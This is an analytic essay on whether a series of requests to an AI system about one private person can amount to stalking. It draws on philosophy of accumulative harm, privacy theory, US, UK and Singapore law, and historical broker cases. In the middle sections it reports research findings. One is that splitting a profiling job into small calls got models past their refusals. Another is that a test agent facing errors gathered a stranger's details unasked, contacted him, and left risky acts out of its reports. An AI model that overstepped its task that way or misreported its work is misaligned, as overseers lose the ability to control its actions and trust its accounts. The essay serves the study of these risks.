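In an online pile-on, hundreds or thousands of people criticise or insult one person, and many of them write only once. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called this kind of harm accumulative harm, which Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* reports he defined as harm that many people bring about when no single person's action is enough to cause it. Kernohan's example is car exhaust, which is unhealthy only when it comes from many cars. The definition fits a pile-on but not a lone stalker, who causes all the harm himself. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg noted that such harms are awkward to regulate because a complete ban also stops harmless and useful instances of the activity. A ban on criticising people online would have the same problem.

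Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers resembles a pile-on more than his Bad Old Days case does. Each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as in the Bad Old Days, but no torturer makes any of them noticeably worse off. Parfit thinks each torturer still acts just as wrongly. One reason could be that each adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal. That argument does not apply to a pile-on, where each participant adds a tiny amount to only one person.

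Parfit prefers an argument that does apply here. A person acts wrongly by joining a group whose members together make others suffer, provided he knows this and believes that enough of them will take part. Someone who adds an insult below ten thousand others meets both conditions, but someone who posts the first critical reply, or never sees the rest, may not. The writer Julian Sanchez thinks unintended, cumulative harm is the hardest kind to deal with. A "friendly" compliment can become part of an intimidating series because of a dozen other remarks the speaker never saw.

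Philosophers have debated the same problem with microaggressions, small slights that reflect a bias against a marginalised group. In *Microaggression Accountability*, Jones explains Christina Friedlaender's 2018 argument that victims often should not blame the individuals responsible. Many of those people do not know what they are doing and could not be expected to know. The harm also cannot be divided fairly among them. If people keep stepping on someone's foot, the last one to do it causes far more pain than the first. Friedlaender would instead hold people responsible for educating themselves and not repeating the act.

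Jones replies that a person who is not to blame for the whole harm can still be to blame for contributing to it. Suppose a teacher having a bad day snaps at a child whom other teachers and pupils constantly bully. An apology for the remark alone would be incomplete, because the teacher has also added to the child's suffering. Jones also doesn't think that whoever reaches a tipping point deserves all the blame. For example, if it takes 1,000 vegans to benefit the environment, the thousandth deserves no more praise than the other 999.

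The teacher example is persuasive partly because a teacher ought to know which children are being bullied. If neither knew, two teachers could make the same remark and one would deserve more blame only because of what other people had done. Jones would still blame people who did not know, drawing on T. M. Scanlon's view that an act can be blameworthy if it reveals a faulty attitude, even when the person could not have avoided it. This works better for prejudice than for a pile-on, where a participant may have written one polite criticism with no ill will. Friedlaender's approach seems fairer to that participant, who is not blamed at first but has a duty to stop after learning what is happening. An organiser who recruits the crowd to frighten someone has no such excuse, because each message carries out the organiser's plan even if its writer knows nothing about it.

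### A victim who never finds out

Royakkers defined stalking by what the victim experiences rather than by what outsiders observe or what the stalker intends, because outsiders often cannot see stalking and he doubted that stalkers would admit their intentions. He also argued that a stalker has no power over a victim who does not experience the acts as stalking. Guelke and Sorell similarly set aside cases in which the victim is unaware of the stalker's attention, because they are unusual.

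Suppose a man tracks a woman's movements for months and she never finds out. She does not suffer, so there are no small harms to add up, unless a loss of privacy harms someone who never learns of it. He has not told her anything either, and that would still be true if he sent flowers after a refusal and her sister threw them away before she saw them. Anyone who still thinks he wronged her must be thinking of what he was trying to do. If he was planning to frighten her, he acted wrongly from the first step. Unlike added harm and changed meaning, a wrongful plan does not depend on what the victim experiences. The target of a series of requests to an AI system usually knows nothing about them, so until the user acts on the answers, the best reason to call the series wrong is the plan behind it.

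## From scattered facts to a dossier

Some writers on privacy think that compiling a file on someone can wrong them before anyone uses it. Their argument rests on the mosaic effect, in which facts that reveal little separately reveal much when combined. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a volunteer who let an AI system search for public information about them. None of the volunteer's social media posts was sensitive by itself, and many were about cafés and restaurants. Together, they revealed a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough idea of the volunteer's wealth. The volunteer confirmed that this was accurate and was deeply shocked.

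The volunteer had never published a weekly routine or an income. The system inferred both, so the finished file contained information that no source did. Anyone who may read each public post may also read all of them, but that doesn't make everything in the file public.

Chen and colleagues sort personal information by how much work it takes to get. People state some of it outright, such as an email address on a staff page. A careful reader can infer more from a single source. For example, a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make in Melbourne, has probably revealed their city. The rest emerges only when someone combines several sources, which is known as the mosaic effect.

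Daniel Solove, an American law professor, calls this gathering of facts aggregation. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) he treats it as a privacy problem separate from spying on people or publishing their secrets. People give small facts to shops, employers and friends, and do not expect anyone to put them together. Someone who does so upsets that expectation and gains power over the person. In the Keller log, the user combines dull facts and learns where and when to find Keller. A file compiled this way can also mislead, because it leaves out the circumstances that explained each fact.

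Expectations are a weak basis, though, because they change. Once everyone knows that a machine can assemble a file in minutes, nobody can expect the facts about them to stay scattered, so they would seem to lose nothing when a machine collects them. To avoid that conclusion, one has to say what people are entitled to expect, whatever machines can do.

### The setting a fact came from

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed such a standard in 2004, called contextual integrity. Each setting in which people share information, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, has norms about who may pass on what. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. In Chen and colleagues' summary of her theory, a flow has five features: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves.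 If a doctor tells a patient's employer about an illness, the information is the same as in the clinic, but the recipient and the terms have changed.

On this view, the fact that information is already public does not settle whether a new use of it is acceptable. A Chinese student complained online that the university had publicised competition results with the winners' names, classes and photographs. The student had objected without success, then discovered how easily a stranger could find the articles by searching. More than 13,000 people liked the post. The university published the articles to promote itself, which is a different purpose from helping a stranger look into a particular student.

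Contextual integrity clearly distinguishes the two possible users of the Keller log. Keller's colleagues know the working hours because they share an office. Passing those hours to a former partner whom Keller has told to stay away would break the norms of the workplace, while a process server would use them for a court case, in which somebody has to find the other side. But to apply the test, a provider would need to know the user's relationship to Keller and what the answer is for, and the log shows neither.

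A single request can also fail Nissenbaum's test, since giving one private phone number to the wrong person is enough to break a norm. Aggregation becomes a problem only as a file grows. A provider that applied both ideas would watch for single sensitive facts as well as growing files.

Norms can be unclear or unjust, and a new technology may not have any yet. Nissenbaum therefore favours existing norms only by default, and accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Much about AI is still open to dispute, because people have had very little time to agree on what a neighbour may ask a chatbot about them.

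### Jones, Carpenter and two hours of data

American judges have used mosaic reasoning to limit what the police can collect. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. The Supreme Court ruled against them on the narrow ground that they had physically interfered with the car. But five justices, in two opinions, thought that long tracking could invade privacy even though anyone may watch a car on a public road. Justice Sotomayor worried that a record of someone's movements reveals their family life, politics, religion and sexual relationships.

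The US Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in its majority opinion in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements".

If a large collection of someone's data is private but a small part of it is not, judges have to decide how much data is too much. According to *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, courts struggled with this question, for example over whether two days of data would be excessive.

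The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene, and received about two hours of location data on the man they later charged. The Court held, six to three, that this was a search, rejecting the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as one. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the majority found no precedent for applying the Fourth Amendment only when police conduct "goes too far".

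Stevens & Lee suggest that the Court's decision may end the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law in practice. That may be too strong, because the decision covered only phone location data. The Court removed the need to count hours of that data, partly because even a short record can reveal something deeply private. It did not decide how to treat other records, such as search histories or payments, so judges may still have to ask when a collection of those becomes revealing.

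The rulings suggest two ways to deal with a mosaic. One is to count facts until a picture emerges, and the other is to protect certain kinds of fact from the start. A provider could use the second for home addresses and daily movements, but it would not work for Keller's employer or mutual friends, because people constantly ask about such things and each answer reveals little.

But only the reasoning carries over, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the state, not private firms or individuals. The U.S. Supreme Court describes the amendment's purpose as protecting people against arbitrary invasions by "governmental officials". NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect precise location data. After *Chatrie*, the police would normally need a warrant to get that data, but the ruling does not stop Starbucks from collecting it. Similarly, Keller could not invoke the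 Fourth Amendment against a former partner who compiles a file, or against the AI company whose system helps him.

### Thirty researchers, starting from a name

The effort needed to find and combine scattered public facts about people long protected them. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that protection is left. They recruited 30 consenting first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference and built an AI agent to search the web for each person, starting with only a name and main affiliation. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same job by hand. Human checkers reviewed every fact the agent reported.

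| Who did the search | Facts per person | Accuracy | Minutes per person | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 | 3% |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 | 3% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 30% |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 | None |

With either of the two most productive models, the agent found more than six times as many facts as the students did. A profile made with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than three dollars. GPT-4.1 produced the longest profiles, but about a fifth of their contents were wrong, so Gemini 2.5 Pro probably supplied more correct facts per person. Errors can also hurt people in a harassment campaign, since a wrong address can send harassers to a stranger's home.

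The totals exaggerate the danger in one respect, because they count a journal article the same as a correct home address, which would be far more useful to a stalker. Many of the facts were about achievements, such as publications and awards, or a person's public profiles and posts. When Chen and colleagues asked people to rate the sensitivity of various kinds of information from 1 to 7, achievements scored 3.1 and location 6.9. Health and finances both scored 7.0, but the agent found almost nothing about either.

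Academics are also unusually easy to look up, because universities and publishers post so much about them online. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. This time the agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts as accurate. Academics' visibility seems to explain only part of the first result. After seeing their profiles, three quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them felt it was out of their control.

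The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so a current agent could probably find more. The results are a poorer guide to whether a current model would agree to try.

Without web search, three of the five older models refused most requests for a profile, and the answers the models did give were almost entirely wrong. Oddly, with search switched on, none refused except the "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a product that carries out long searches by itself, which refused every time. The others were cautious when they could find very little and complied when they could find something.

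Yet the same Gemini model almost never refused when it worked inside the researchers' agent, where each call covered only a small part of the job. Chen and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse work that would invade someone's privacy, but this made almost no difference. The likely reason is that a model can recognise a request for a profile more easily than a request for a fragment of one. The Keller log has the same problem, but its fragments arrive over six weeks instead of a few minutes.

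### Sixty people disagree about looking

Before running these tests, Chen and colleagues asked 60 other people how invasive it would be for someone to learn things about them in six situations, including dating, online gaming and dealings with neighbours. In every situation, participants rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than plainly stated facts or conclusions drawn from one source.

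That seems to support Solove, but the ratings do not prove that people object to the combining itself. A conclusion about someone's daily routine is more sensitive than an email address, however the searcher reached it. People might have been just as upset to find the routine written out on a single page.

The participants also said whether a stranger invades someone's privacy by systematically building a profile of them from public information. Their answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". Chen and colleagues think the contrast between the two results supports Nissenbaum, because it suggests that simply dividing facts into public and private does not capture what people care about. The contrast could equally mean that people dislike the outcome but disagree about whether anyone did wrong in producing it.

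The group of 60 was small, mostly male and recruited through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, so its views can't be generalized to the public. Still, a provider that treated every search for public facts as abuse would be enforcing a rule that the participants disagreed about.

### What happens when somebody uses the file

The worst harm usually comes later, when somebody publishes the file or acts on it. Doxxing means disclosing someone's personal information without consent, typically to an audience that wishes them harm. Zhan, He and colleagues interviewed 18 survivors of doxxing in mainland China for *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026). Some attackers had technical skills or bought leaked data, but more often they were ordinary people, such as strangers from a comment section, fans of a celebrity, classmates, colleagues, customers and former partners.

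Much of the material attackers used was ordinary too. One survivor's university had listed her awards and activities on its website, and a magazine had printed another's full name and home address. The harm came when attackers put such pieces together, attached them to a real name and passed them to people who were already hostile. One man's parents ran a business and could not ignore the abusive phone calls, because any call might have been from a customer. Another survivor said attackers sent funeral wreaths and knives.

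Facts can also lose their context with age. Attackers dug up posts that survivors had written years earlier and forgotten. One woman compared this to strangers showing pages of a diary she had never meant to share, although the posts had once been visible to others.

Seven of the 18 survivors started to dox their attackers in return, though none went through with it. Some saw it as justice, and others thought nobody else would help them. This complicates the second explanation of the Keller log, in which the user is a victim preparing for court. A person can begin a file for protection and later be tempted to use it for revenge. So even a provider that knew the user was a victim could not assume that every later request was innocent.

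The survivors thought AI was making attacks easier. One told Zhan and colleagues, "Now you just type a few words, and it tells you everything". This is an impression rather than a measurement, and survivors often had to guess how their attackers had worked. China also requires people to verify their identity before using major platforms, which survivors believed made it easier to link their accounts. But ordinary people with a grudge were already assembling files by hand. If a tool reduces the work to a few minutes, more of them will probably do it.

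### A dossier nobody asked for

An agent can also start collecting information about someone when its user has shown no interest in that person. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) tested how agents react to everyday technical errors, such as a missing file. In one run, the user asked the agent to analyze a data file on a website, but the site kept blocking the agent with an error message. The agent widened its search until it found the site owner's CV, which contained an email address and links to personal profiles. It then emailed the owner to ask for the file and kept looking through the owner's other pages until time ran out. The email tool was simulated, so the owner never received the message.

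Jha and colleagues call the episode "autonomous doxxing" and the agent's findings a dossier. Both terms are rather strong for a few contact details and links that nobody published. Such cases were also uncommon. In 912 runs in which an agent using GPT-5 met a simulated error, the researchers counted 20 instances of agents gathering other people's details unasked and passing them on, and 192 instances of agents contacting outsiders or preparing to. Across all the models, the agents' final reports left out about half of the risky behaviour the researchers identified.

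The user in that run had no plan to harm anyone. The prompt was a harmless question about a data file, but the agent's searches, judged alone, might lead a provider to suspect the user of pursuing the site's owner. The provider would have to read both the prompt and the searches to see that the agent had changed the task.

### Why the number of prompts is a poor measure

One request to an agent can replace most of the Keller log, and some widely used products already accept such requests. Chen and colleagues gave the AI assistants of eleven large platforms only usernames and asked for profiles based on the platforms' data. Eight complied, one complied only when the researchers asked indirectly, and two refused.

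A rule that flags many prompts about one person would therefore catch the user who types twelve questions about Keller and miss the one who types a single instruction. It would also catch a biographer, who may ask hundreds of questions about one subject. A better measure would start with how much the file contains about one private person, how many separate parts of that person's life it draws on, and whether it reveals a home, a routine or a way to make contact. None of these depends on how many prompts the user typed.

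An agent may even make a series easier to detect. If the provider's own agent does all the work, every step happens in one conversation. A single-context monitor, which scores one prompt or conversation without using information from others, could then evaluate the whole series, as long as it processed the agent's steps as well as the user's prompt.

That advantage disappears when users run their own software and call the provider's model for one small step at a time, as Chen and colleagues did. The provider receives hundreds of narrow calls, few of which look like a request for a dossier. Although the user typed a single name, the provider has to piece the calls together before it can judge the series.

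## Element by element: what carries over to requests made of an AI

A provider that has linked a series of requests still has to decide what to look for in them. Stalking law supplies a list of elements, but lawmakers wrote it for courts, which can hear from a victim and a defendant, whereas a provider usually has only the log.

| Element | What a court sees | What a provider sees | Does it carry over? |
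|---|---|---|---|
| A series of acts | Incidents that witnesses and records describe | Requests it still stores and can link to one user | Yes |
| One target | The victim, often as a witness | A name or description, which may fit several people | Yes, if it is clearly the same person |
| A continuing purpose | What connects the incidents | How the requests fit together | In part: the log shows a purpose but not which one |
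| Contact or pursuit | Visits, calls and messages | Answers and drafts, but not what the user did with them | No, unless an agent makes the contact |
| Unwantedness | Refusals, blocked accounts, court orders | Usually nothing | Rarely |
| Effect on the victim | Testimony about fear and changed habits | Nothing | No |
| A reasonable person's view | The facts the defendant had | Some of those facts | Only in part |
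| State of mind | Conduct, words and the defendant's own account | What the user types, true or false | Yes, when the user is open about it |
| No legitimate purpose | An explanation that the other side can challenge | An explanation that nobody has checked, or none | In part |
| A threat, in some laws | Words or conduct that threatened the victim | Threatening words in a prompt, sent or not | Yes, and one prompt may be enough |

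The closest attempts to use this kind of reasoning outside a courtroom concern social media. *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, explains to online platforms how to recognise harassment, and Singapore has a rule for judging messages together. Both deal mainly with material that people post or send and others can see.

### What no single request can show

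If twelve strangers each typed one line of the Keller log, each about a different person, a check that scores requests one at a time would give them the same twelve scores as the user who typed all twelve about Keller, assuming the names make no difference. The check would have to either let the whole log through or stop twelve people with ordinary errands. A more capable model would not help, because the two cases differ only in that one user made all the requests and they were all about one person, and no single line contains either fact.

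Adding up the scores for each account would not be enough either, because a process server who looked up twelve people in six weeks could reach the same total as the Keller user. The provider has to group requests by the person they are about as well as by the user who made them.

Singapore's lawmakers adopted similar reasoning for online harassment. Under the bill published in the Singapore Government Gazette, a message that would not be harassment by itself counts as harassment if it would be when considered together with others. Whoever applies the rule must consider the number of messages, the period they span, their nature and the circumstances. Parliament passed the law in November 2025. The commission that enforces it was due to start on 29 June 2026, according to Mothership's *S'pore's online harms agency to start on Jun. 29* (2026). The Straits Times lists harassment and stalking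 among the commission's first five priorities.

For AI systems, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes something similar to protect users from psychological harm. A chatbot's affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless once but harmful when repeated, so the paper treats a single detection as a signal to follow over time, not as evidence of harm. But its method scores the chatbot's replies, and the person at risk is the user, whereas Keller takes no part in the conversation.

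A continuing purpose is harder to carry over than a common target. English judges look for a connection between incidents, and the requests in the Keller log are connected because the county, the car and the working hours all help the user find Keller. But those requests would be just as connected if the user were applying for a restraining order.

### A request is not contact

By day 42 the user may not have done anything to Keller. The letter is the only one of the twelve answers written for Keller to read, and the provider does not know whether the user sent it. If the user had not sent the letter and deleted everything the next day, Keller would have experienced nothing.

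Most stalking law concerns acts that reach the victim or the people around them. Alaska requires repeated "nonconsensual contact", according to LibreTexts's *Stalking*. Singapore's bill associates stalking with communicating, being active in online places the victim visits, and making one's presence felt there. Citron, a law professor, says cyberstalking typically includes defamation, impersonation, threats and the disclosure of private information, all of which involve saying something to the victim or others.

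Ofcom expects to find harassment on services where users post or send things to one another, but thinks it is unlikely to appear on search services, except when a search turns up a post from somewhere else. This part of its guidance therefore does not apply to search services. A chatbot that looks up Keller's employer does much the same job as a search engine.

Some definitions are wider. Fordham University's includes anyone who "monitors, observes, surveils" another person by any method or device, and the English list of acts associated with stalking includes watching someone. Six weeks of research on Keller might well count as monitoring. But Fordham also requires that the conduct would make a reasonable person afraid or cause them substantial distress, which is hard to apply when the person doesn't know about it. Asking how Keller would feel on discovering the log would not distinguish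 the two users, because almost anyone would be alarmed to find such a file, including a harasser whose victim had compiled it for court.

Preparation and assistance are closer legal comparisons. A user who gathers facts for a campaign is preparing it, and a provider that supplies those facts may be assisting. In English law, nobody can be an accessory to stalking unless someone was stalked. But McGlynn and colleagues explain that three separate offences of encouraging or assisting a crime can apply even if the crime never happens.

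Liability for assisting an offence depends more on the helper's state of mind than on how often they helped. Ofcom gives the example of a post explaining how to monitor a partner's messages or movements, which is likely to be illegal even if posted only once. The helper must either intend to assist the offence or believe that someone will commit it, and McGlynn and colleagues stress that belief is more than suspicion. Twelve ordinary requests about Keller might make a reviewer suspicious, but they would be unlikely to convince her that someone was going to commit a crime.

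In stalking law, therefore, the series of acts is itself the wrong, while a series of requests in a log is only evidence of what the user may be preparing, and that evidence can mislead.

An AI agent that sends messages is an exception. If the user told an agent to email Keller every Monday, each email would be contact, and a court could treat the emails as a course of conduct. For posts made by bots, Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) directs platforms to consider the state of mind of the person controlling the bot. North Dakota now forbids using an AI-powered robot to stalk or harass others, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Stalking and Harassment*. Both rules cover a machine that carries out the harassment, whereas the Keller user asks an AI for information and drafts.

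### A refusal the provider cannot see

A court can usually find out whether the victim told the defendant to stop. Under the statute published by the Kentucky Legislature, the grade of the offence can depend on whether the defendant had received a protective order or otherwise had actual notice of it. An AI provider rarely sees protective orders, and it may not see the victim tell the user to stop, since that may have happened by text message, by phone or in person.

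Ofcom describes the same difficulty on social media. A photograph of a front door looks harmless, but it can frighten a woman if her abusive former partner posts it to show that he knows where she lives. Ofcom thinks a platform would probably need information from her, or from someone acting for her, to recognise this. She can report the photograph because she has seen it, but Keller doesn't know about the requests and so can't report them.

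Two lines in the log might still reveal a refusal by accident. On day 8 the user supplied notes of every contact with Keller, and on day 15 an exchange of messages. If Keller wrote "please don't contact me again" and the user then sent nine more messages, the provider has good evidence that the user is the harasser. If the roles are reversed, the evidence suggests that Keller is. Who asked whom to stop may be the most useful fact in the log, and a provider that only counted requests or looked for sensitive topics would miss it. The user could have altered the messages or left some out, so this evidence is not conclusive.

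A clear refusal doesn't by itself make further attempts harassment, because people may have good reasons to continue. Process servers deliver court papers to defendants who rarely want them. A politician can refuse to speak to a biographer, but the biographer may still read old speeches and interview former colleagues. The judgment depends on what the person refused and whether the user is now trying to get around that refusal.

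### An unfinished series with one side of the story

A court usually judges a series after it has ended, or at least after someone has complained, and the defendant can answer the accusation. A provider sees the series while it is still growing and has heard only from the user.

On day 8 the provider has little to judge, because the user has asked only for a summary, an employer's name and a timeline. By day 38 the user also has a county, a description of a car and Keller's likely working hours. If the provider waits until the purpose of the series is clear, a harasser will already have most of what he wanted. But if it suspends the account on day 38, it will never see the day 42 request for half a page about how all this has affected the user. That request fits a court application better than any earlier one, though a rejected man could also have made it.

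Waiting therefore gives the provider more evidence but also gives the user more help. Courts face this problem less often because they usually judge acts that have already happened. They also have the results of a police investigation. The US Department of Justice calls stalking a "pattern-based, rather than an incident-based, crime" and says that responding to it often takes specialised knowledge and a lot of investigative work. Police can interview Keller, but a provider can normally question only the user.

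British law already has a test for companies that must judge with incomplete information. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a platform decides whether it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that a post is illegal, which Ofcom explains takes less evidence than a criminal conviction. The platform must have such grounds to infer both the conduct and the state of mind that the offence requires, and no such grounds to infer a defence. Ofcom adds that platforms cannot ignore state of mind just because it is hard to judge.

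This test was not written for private questions to a chatbot, and the Keller log would not meet it anyway. The provider has no evidence of contact and doesn't know what the user intends. Preparing for court is also a reasonable explanation of the log, and such an explanation can amount to a defence. Under Ofcom's approach, a platform does not have to decide which explanation is more likely. It should not treat the material as illegal if there are reasonable grounds to infer the innocent one.

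### Requests made somewhere else

A court can combine evidence from many places. Ofcom says a single post can be part of a course of conduct whose other acts took place offline. Singapore's Ministry of Law says following or approaching someone in person may be considered together with what happened online. One of the bill's examples is a man who joins every online community his victim belongs to, across several services.

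A provider sees only the requests it receives. If the Keller user had looked up the county, the car and the working hours through another company, neither company would have enough information to judge the user. The first would see nine requests that looked like they came from someone in a dispute. The second would know from the other three that somebody wanted to find Keller, but would not see the messages that might explain why.

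The missing requests might also be innocent. The applicant may have asked another system how restraining orders work, or talked to a lawyer. A provider therefore can't conclude that a user is harmless just because it finds nothing suspicious, and if it does find something, it can't assume that the missing requests would be worse.

Companies could fill some of these gaps by sharing information about their users, but they would be circulating untested accusations. A public body is better placed to combine the evidence. Singapore's commission can order platforms to disable any accounts a perpetrator creates in future, or to collect information that may identify a user, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex*. But that process is designed for people who know that someone has harmed them, and Keller may not know that.

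### What users say about themselves

A provider can have better evidence of intent than a court. Judges and juries often have to infer what a defendant was thinking from what he did, and by then he has a strong reason to lie. A chatbot user may describe his plans before acting on them, without expecting his words to be used as evidence. The Florida man who told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his former girlfriend gave OpenAI more direct evidence of intent than prosecutors have in many stalking cases.

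Some people are surprisingly open. Brett Dadig, whom American prosecutors accused of stalking more than ten women, talked on his own podcast about how ChatGPT was helping him, according to Futurism. But cases like these are the most likely to come to light, because the men involved said so much. They do not show how often harassers reveal their plans to a chatbot, since those who say little are the hardest to count.

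A hostile statement is also better evidence than an innocent one. Anyone who wants Keller's working hours has a reason to mention a court case, whether or not there is one. Hardly anyone has a reason to invent a wish to frighten Keller, although some people write fiction, make jokes or say things in anger that they don't mean. A provider can therefore give considerable weight to a declared wish to harm someone and treat a reassuring explanation with caution.

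Relying on stated intent alone would still miss the Keller log, and no general assumption about intent works for both stalkers and victims. McGlynn and colleagues found that xAI instructs its chatbot, Grok, to "assume good intent" and to refuse certain requests only when the user's intent is clear. They argue that this is a poor rule for ambiguous questions about a person's routine, workplace or address. But assuming bad intent instead would turn away people who need help. Testers at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, found that answers written to help a victim plan for her safety can also contain information that a stalker could use.

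### Less evidence for a milder response

A refusal is also far milder than a conviction. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because a wrong verdict can take away someone's freedom. It would make little sense to require the same proof before a chatbot declines to work out when Keller is at work.

The law professor Lorna Woods made a similar argument about platforms in *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, a response to Ofcom's draft. She argued that platforms should apply a civil standard of proof because the system is regulatory, not criminal. Platforms can also write rules that are stricter than the law, and Ofcom cannot make them carry posts they do not want.

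Singapore's bill fits the same idea. Its rule for judging messages together applies when a victim reports online harassment to the commission and the commission decides whether to issue directions. The bill leaves that rule out of the definition of online harassment for two parts that allow civil claims. So a group of messages can be enough for an order to a platform even where it would not support a civil claim under those parts.

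Providers also have options between refusing one answer and closing an account. In its guidance on protecting women and girls, Ofcom suggests "timeouts" for users who repeatedly try to misuse a service to target victims, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online*. An AI provider could similarly stop helping a user look up one person without restricting the rest of the account.

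This argument does not extend to suspension. The applicant may lose the draft of her statement as well as her timeline, and some of her income if she depends on the system for her job. The company that accuses her also decides the case, and she may not learn which requests caused the suspension. An appeal helps only if someone hears it before she needs the documents.

A police referral can be worse, even though it is not a punishment. Officers may question her about a man who is harassing her, and he may gladly claim to be the victim. The police can investigate properly, which is a good reason to refer urgent cases to them, but a provider cannot call a referral mild just because somebody else will make the decision. If the innocent and guilty explanations of a log are equally likely, the evidence does not meet even the civil standard of proof, which requires a claim to be more likely true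 than not.

Softer responses can also have drawbacks. Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots have started to direct more users to its helpline, without distinguishing between people who need different kinds of support. Calls have risen considerably, and many come from people Refuge is not the right service for. Sorting these calls takes staff time away from the people Refuge is meant to help.

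### What the series can justify

If stalking law carried over intact, a provider could treat a long enough series of requests about one person as misuse. The missing elements rule that out, but they leave room for a narrower principle:

*A provider should judge requests about one private person together when their combined answers would help someone find, watch or repeatedly contact that person. The series alone can justify a closer look, a question to the user, or withholding the answers that would add most to the danger. Before the provider treats the user as a harasser, it also needs evidence that separates harassment from lawful reasons for the same requests. The more a response would cost an innocent user, the stronger that evidence must be.*

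That evidence could be a declared wish to frighten the target, a refusal that the user is trying to get around, or notice from outside the chat. The provider does not have to wait until the target has suffered before acting on any of these. The principle also sets no minimum number of prompts, so it covers an agent that builds the whole file from one instruction, and an explicit threat does not have to be part of a series.

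In the Keller log, the provider would have reason to look more closely by day 25, when the user asks for the county after asking for the employer and any other names. It could still answer, since a county is a large area and an applicant may need it to choose the right court. The working hours, which the user asks for on day 38, are more dangerous in combination with the employer and the car. The provider could ask why the user needs them, or decline and explain how to have court papers served. It would have no grounds to suspend the account.

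The messages from day 15 could change this. If they showed that Keller had told the user to stay away, the provider could refuse to draft another personal letter and stop helping the user locate Keller. It might suspend the user if he also wrote that he planned to wait outside Keller's office. If the messages showed that Keller was the one who would not stop, the provider would have a reason to keep helping with the court file.

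A determined user could find Keller's working hours another way, so withholding them may do little to protect Keller. That is true of many precautions, and it is a good reason not to make the applicant suffer much for this one. A more serious weakness of the principle is that a former partner who says nothing about his plans, uploads no refusal and asks only ordinary questions would still get most of the help he wants. A provider could stop him by treating the pattern itself as proof, but it would then have to stop the applicant too.

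## What providers knew: the duty of a supplier and the known cases

Private detectives and information brokers had to decide whether to help strangers find people long before AI companies did. Robert Bardo, who killed Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989, hired a detective agency in Tucson, Arizona, about six weeks before the murder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Records Led Suspect to Actress-Victim*, he brought a publicity photograph of her with a personal message on it. He told the agency she was an old friend and he wanted her address to send her a gift.

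For $250, the agency asked a contact in California to find the address, which apparently came from Schaeffer's driving licence. According to A&E, this kind of search was completely legal at the time. An employee said afterwards that the agency would never have taken the case if it had known what Bardo would do.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles screened the people who asked for its records. For as little as a dollar, anyone could fill in a form saying who they were, whom they were looking for and why. Staff would accept a class reunion as a reason but would turn away someone who wanted to meet another driver socially. Officials conceded that people could lie on the form. The public made more than 16 million requests for driver and vehicle information in a year, many to check what job or loan applicants had said.

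The most alarming evidence about Bardo was a letter he had recently sent his sister, suggesting that if he could not have Schaeffer, no one would. When a detective asked for his reasons, Bardo mentioned only the gift.

California later restricted access to the records (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The restriction protects addresses without requiring anyone to judge a customer's motives, but it also makes them harder to get for people with good reasons to ask. Schaeffer's parents sued the detective, Bardo's family, and the shop that sold the gun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fan Accused in Killing Feels 'Guilty'* (1990).

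### Five orders about Amy Boyer

Ten years after Schaeffer's death, a New Hampshire man named Liam Youens placed a series of orders that looks a lot like the Keller log. He had been obsessed with Amy Boyer since they were in high school together, according to *The Amy Boyer Case*, a history by the American privacy group EPIC. He bought information about her from Docusearch, an online broker. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion in the case, *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc* (Dalianis, 2003), gives the dates.

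| Date in 1999 | What Youens ordered | Fee | What he received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Date of birth | $20 | The birth dates of several other Amy Boyers |
| 30 July | Social security number | $45 | The number, on 2 August |
| 3 August | Workplace | $109 | Nothing, and later a refund |
| 20 August | Workplace again | $109 | The address, on 8 September |
| 6 September | Home address | $30 | The address, on 7 September |

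On 15 October, Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and then killed himself.

Docusearch's business was filling orders like these. *Can the Internet Kill?* (Sweet, 2003), a legal commentary on the case, lists lawyers looking for witnesses and banks pursuing debtors among the customers of such brokers. But Youens's orders look stranger when read together. After the first search found the wrong women, he gave Docusearch Boyer's home address himself. He then paid twice for her workplace and, five weeks after supplying her home address, paid the company to find it.

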